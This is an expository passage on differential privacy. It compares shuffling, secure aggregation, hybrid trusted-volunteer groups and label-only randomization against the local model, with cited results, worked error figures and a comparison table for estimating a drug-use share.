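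Some statistics are hard to estimate accurately if each person sends only one message. Suppose a browser company wants to know how many different home pages its users have. One person can change this number by at most 1, so a trusted collector can publish it with an error of about one page. In the local model, the error is of order n, which is no better than a guess. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* proves that sending one shuffled message per person reduces this error by at most logarithmic factors when δ is extremely small. If some people may send several messages, the error can be of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, even when people send at most one message on average.

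Parity, which a trusted collector can learn from a number of people proportional to d, also remains hard. If each person sends k shuffled messages, learning a parity on d facts takes at least on the order of

2^(d/(k+1))

people. For 60 facts, leaving out constants, this is about a billion people with one message each, a million with two and 33,000 with three. The local minimum was 5.5 × 10^18. These are lower limits, so they don't establish that three messages would be enough.

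A protocol is *robust* if it stays private when many participants drop out or cheat. Cheu and Ullman showed that robust protocols need on the order of 2^(d/2) people to find the parity that best fits imperfect data, however many messages each person sends. Nissim and Yan (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Distribution-Free Parity Learning in the Robust Shuffle Model*, extended this result to data that fit a parity exactly, and sketched a protocol that needs a number of people within a factor polynomial in d of the minimum.

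The barrier disappears without robustness. Bitansky, Erabelli and colleagues (2025), in *Shuffling is Universal*, proved that people can run any central mechanism, including the private parity learner, through a shuffler with essentially the same accuracy, while the collector learns only the result. Because of the limits on robust protocols, though, no version for long parities can still protect people when two-thirds of them drop out. Wei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Additive Randomized Encodings for Shuffle Differential Privacy*, describe the practical obstacle as combining such generality with little burden on each participant. For now, a collector can expect shuffling to help with counts, averages and histograms, but should not rely on it for long parities.

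### Adding up numbers without seeing them

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the collector learn only the sum of people's numbers. In a common design, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Each masked value looks random, but the masks cancel in the total.

The sum still needs noise, and each phone can add a small part of it. Nissim and Yan describe a method by Balle and colleagues in which each phone draws two whole numbers from a Pólya distribution and adds their difference to its value. The differences from all n phones add up to exactly one draw from the whole-number version of Laplace noise. The result is as accurate as a trusted collector's, with a typical error of 1.4 people at ε = 1, and nobody has to see the raw data.

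If some phones drop out, the sum contains too little noise. Nissim and Yan fix this by having each phone add three times its share of the noise, so the guarantee holds even if only a third of participants follow the protocol. When everyone follows it, the typical error is still only 2.4 people.

A single phone's noise protects almost nothing. At ε = 1 with a million people, only about one phone is expected to add any noise other than zero, or three in the robust version. An attacker who gets around the masking therefore sees practically every true answer, whereas with randomized response the attacker would see answers that each person could plausibly deny.

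Secure aggregation also provides only sums, which are enough for proportions, averages and gradient descent. Other computations could use general secure computation, which can run any central algorithm without a trusted party. Cheu and Ullman list its drawbacks, including heavy computation and communication, several rounds of interaction, and the need for everybody to stay connected. Practical versions have been limited to fairly simple computations.

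### A small group that trusts the collector

Some people, such as employees or people testing a product before its release, may be willing to hand over their raw data. *The power of synergy in differential privacy* (Beimel, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) studies how much their data helps when everyone else reports locally.

Suppose the health department wants to find the most common of 1,000 yes/no facts about patients and estimate its share precisely. It has a million local reporters and 5,000 volunteers who give their data to a trusted collector. Using the local reporters alone, it would have to split them into 1,000 groups, one per fact. At ε = 1, each estimate would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and the largest of the 1,000 errors would probably be around 11 points, so the department could easily pick the wrong fact. With the volunteers' data, the collector can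 find a fact within about 5 points of the most common one, because choosing privately from a long list requires little noise when the collector is trusted. But 5,000 people are only enough to measure its share to within about 0.7 points. If the department uses the volunteers' data to choose the fact and the million local reports to measure its share, the error is about 0.1 points.

Beimel and colleagues prove that for some sizes of the two groups, neither can do this task alone. In another of their examples, each record contains a parity problem and a threshold problem (finding the cut-off above which an outcome occurs). The volunteers can learn the parity, which would take the local group exponentially many messages. The local group can learn the threshold, but there are too few volunteers to do so with δ = 0.

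Which group works first can also matter. In one task, the local reporters first find out which of many parity problems needs solving, and the volunteers then solve it. In another, the volunteers first solve a parity problem, and its answer determines which of many hidden values the local reporters should help recover.

Volunteers add little for simple counts. Beimel and colleagues show that if the combined groups can tell two known populations apart, one of the groups could do so almost as well alone. They also assume that both groups come from the same population, which leaves selection bias aside. A health department could not ignore that bias, because people willing to give it their raw drug histories are unlikely to be typical.

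### Randomizing only the label

Sometimes the collector already knows a person's characteristics, and only the outcome, or *label*, is sensitive. An advertising company may know which advertisement someone saw but not whether they bought the product. The health department may know patients' ages but not their diagnoses. People can then randomize only the label, for which *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* gives the following method with K possible labels:

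1. Each person's device sends the label by optimized unary encoding. The positions that hold a 1 give the collector a set of labels.
2. For each of the K labels, the collector works out what the person's gradient would be if that label were the true one. This is possible because the characteristics are public.
3. The collector gives each label in the set a weight of e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and each label outside it a weight of −1/(e^ε + 1), adds up the weighted gradients and multiplies the total by 2(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).
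4. The result equals the true gradient on average, so the collector uses it for one step of gradient descent.

Everybody reports once and in the same round, because the collector can compute gradients for any weights later. For convex losses, the excess loss is of order

√(max{K·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², 1}/n),

and the paper proves that no local method can improve on this order, even with unlimited follow-up questions, once n is at least of order K²·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)². The number of weights in the model doesn't appear in the formula. When people randomize their whole record, by contrast, the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

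The previous method used k-ary randomized response, and its excess loss grew in proportion to K, the number of labels, instead of √K. At ε = 1 with 100 labels, ignoring constants, the older bound requires about 3,400 times as many people as training without privacy, and the new one about 92 times as many. Once ε reaches ln K, which is 2.3 for ten labels, privacy increases the number of people needed by at most a constant factor.

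Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ten labels at ε = 1, randomized response reports the true label only 23% of the time. They raised this rate by shortlisting the likely labels for each photograph and randomizing only among those. If two labels have a combined probability of 90%, randomizing between them gives the true label 66% of the time. The collector gets the shortlists by training a first model on one group's randomized labels and using its predictions for the next group, so each label is still reported only once.

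Training that protects only the labels reached about 20% higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than standard private training, which adds noise to the gradients and protects the photographs as well. The two methods define neighboring datasets differently, so their values of ε aren't directly comparable. At the time, the best private model that protected both photographs and labels reached 69.3% accuracy without extra training data, compared with over 95% without privacy.

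The shortlists may completely exclude labels that are seldom likely. In *BlockRR*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested a randomizer that treats common and rare labels differently, using two versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer photographs than others. For ε up to 3, it gave a better balance between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class. From ε = 4, it was the same as ordinary randomized response.

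In *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid shortlists by using unary encoding for the labels and training the model to predict every bit. In their tests on artificial data, accuracy fell only slightly as K grew, while methods that report a single label became much less accurate.

Randomizing only the label gives weak privacy when a person's other characteristics reveal the label. If a patient's public record lists a medicine that treats only one disease, randomizing the diagnosis does not hide the disease. The guarantee limits only how much the report reveals beyond what the characteristics already show.

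### One share under each option

The table below compares the options for estimating what share of a million people used a drug, at ε = 1.

| Option | Whom people must trust | What that party could expose | Typical noise, people | Typical noise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | The collector | Every raw answer | 1.4 | 0.00014 |
| Secure aggregation, robust version | The cryptography and a third of participants | Nearly every raw answer | 2.4 | 0.00024 |
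| Shuffling, one message each | The shuffler and most participants | Reports at ε₀ = 8.7 | 13 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 volunteers, the rest local | The collector, for the volunteers only | 10,000 raw answers | 955 | 0.095 |
| Randomizing the label only | Nobody with the answer | The characteristics, already public | 960 | 0.096 |
| Local randomized response | Nobody with the answer | Reports at ε = 1 | 960 | 0.096 |

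*δ = 0.000001 for secure aggregation and shuffling, and zero for the others. In every row, people also have to trust the software on their own devices.*

If the million people are themselves a sample from a larger population, every row also has a sampling error of up to 0.05 points. This makes the noise in the top three rows negligible and brings the local survey's total error to about 0.11 points, which is good enough for most purposes. The local model does best when it estimates a single share in a large group. With 100 questions, a trusted collector could answer each at ε = 0.01 with noise of about 0.014 points, while the local model's noise would be about 1 point.

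The table also shows that volunteers and label-only privacy provide almost no benefit here. Volunteers help when they can do part of the task better, and label-only privacy helps when the task has public characteristics that would otherwise need noise.

### Keeping the local model despite its cost

Beimel and colleagues note that once raw data has been collected, thieves can steal it, law enforcement can subpoena it in broad requests, employees can misuse it, and the company can use it for purposes it never announced. Under local differential privacy, none of these can expose raw answers, because the collector never had them. The other options reduce these risks, but people still have to trust someone's future conduct. Beimel and colleagues point out that a shuffler can also be breached or subpoenaed, and that the infrastructure for one may not exist.

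This advantage covers only data that people have already sent. A company can still change its software so that phones send more revealing reports, as Apple did when it raised the daily allowance in a test version of iOS. But it can't remove the noise from old reports, whereas a collector that stores raw answers can change its policy for all of them at once.

The main argument against the local model, made by Beimel and colleagues, is that companies that want accurate results are tempted to choose a large ε, which puts the privacy guarantee in question. The temptation is strong for a company with 10,000 users, because raising ε from 1 to 8 cuts the noise in an estimated share from about 0.96 points to 0.018. But at ε = 8, a single report can raise an observer's belief from 1% to 97%. Beimel and colleagues also argue that the need for so many people favors companies that already have a lot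 of data, and so helps strengthen monopolies. A company with 10 million users would have noise of only 0.03 points at ε = 1.

A small company that needs more accuracy than ε = 1 allows has an alternative to ε = 8. With 10,000 users, it could set ε₀ = 4 and send the reports through an independent shuffler. The shuffled reports would have an ε of about 0.95, with noise of 0.14 points. Anyone who linked a report to its sender could raise a 1% belief to at most 36%, which is far from ideal but much better than the 97% possible at ε = 8. If no independent shuffler is available, it would be more honest for the company to ask people to trust it with their data than to advertise local differential privacy at ε = 8.
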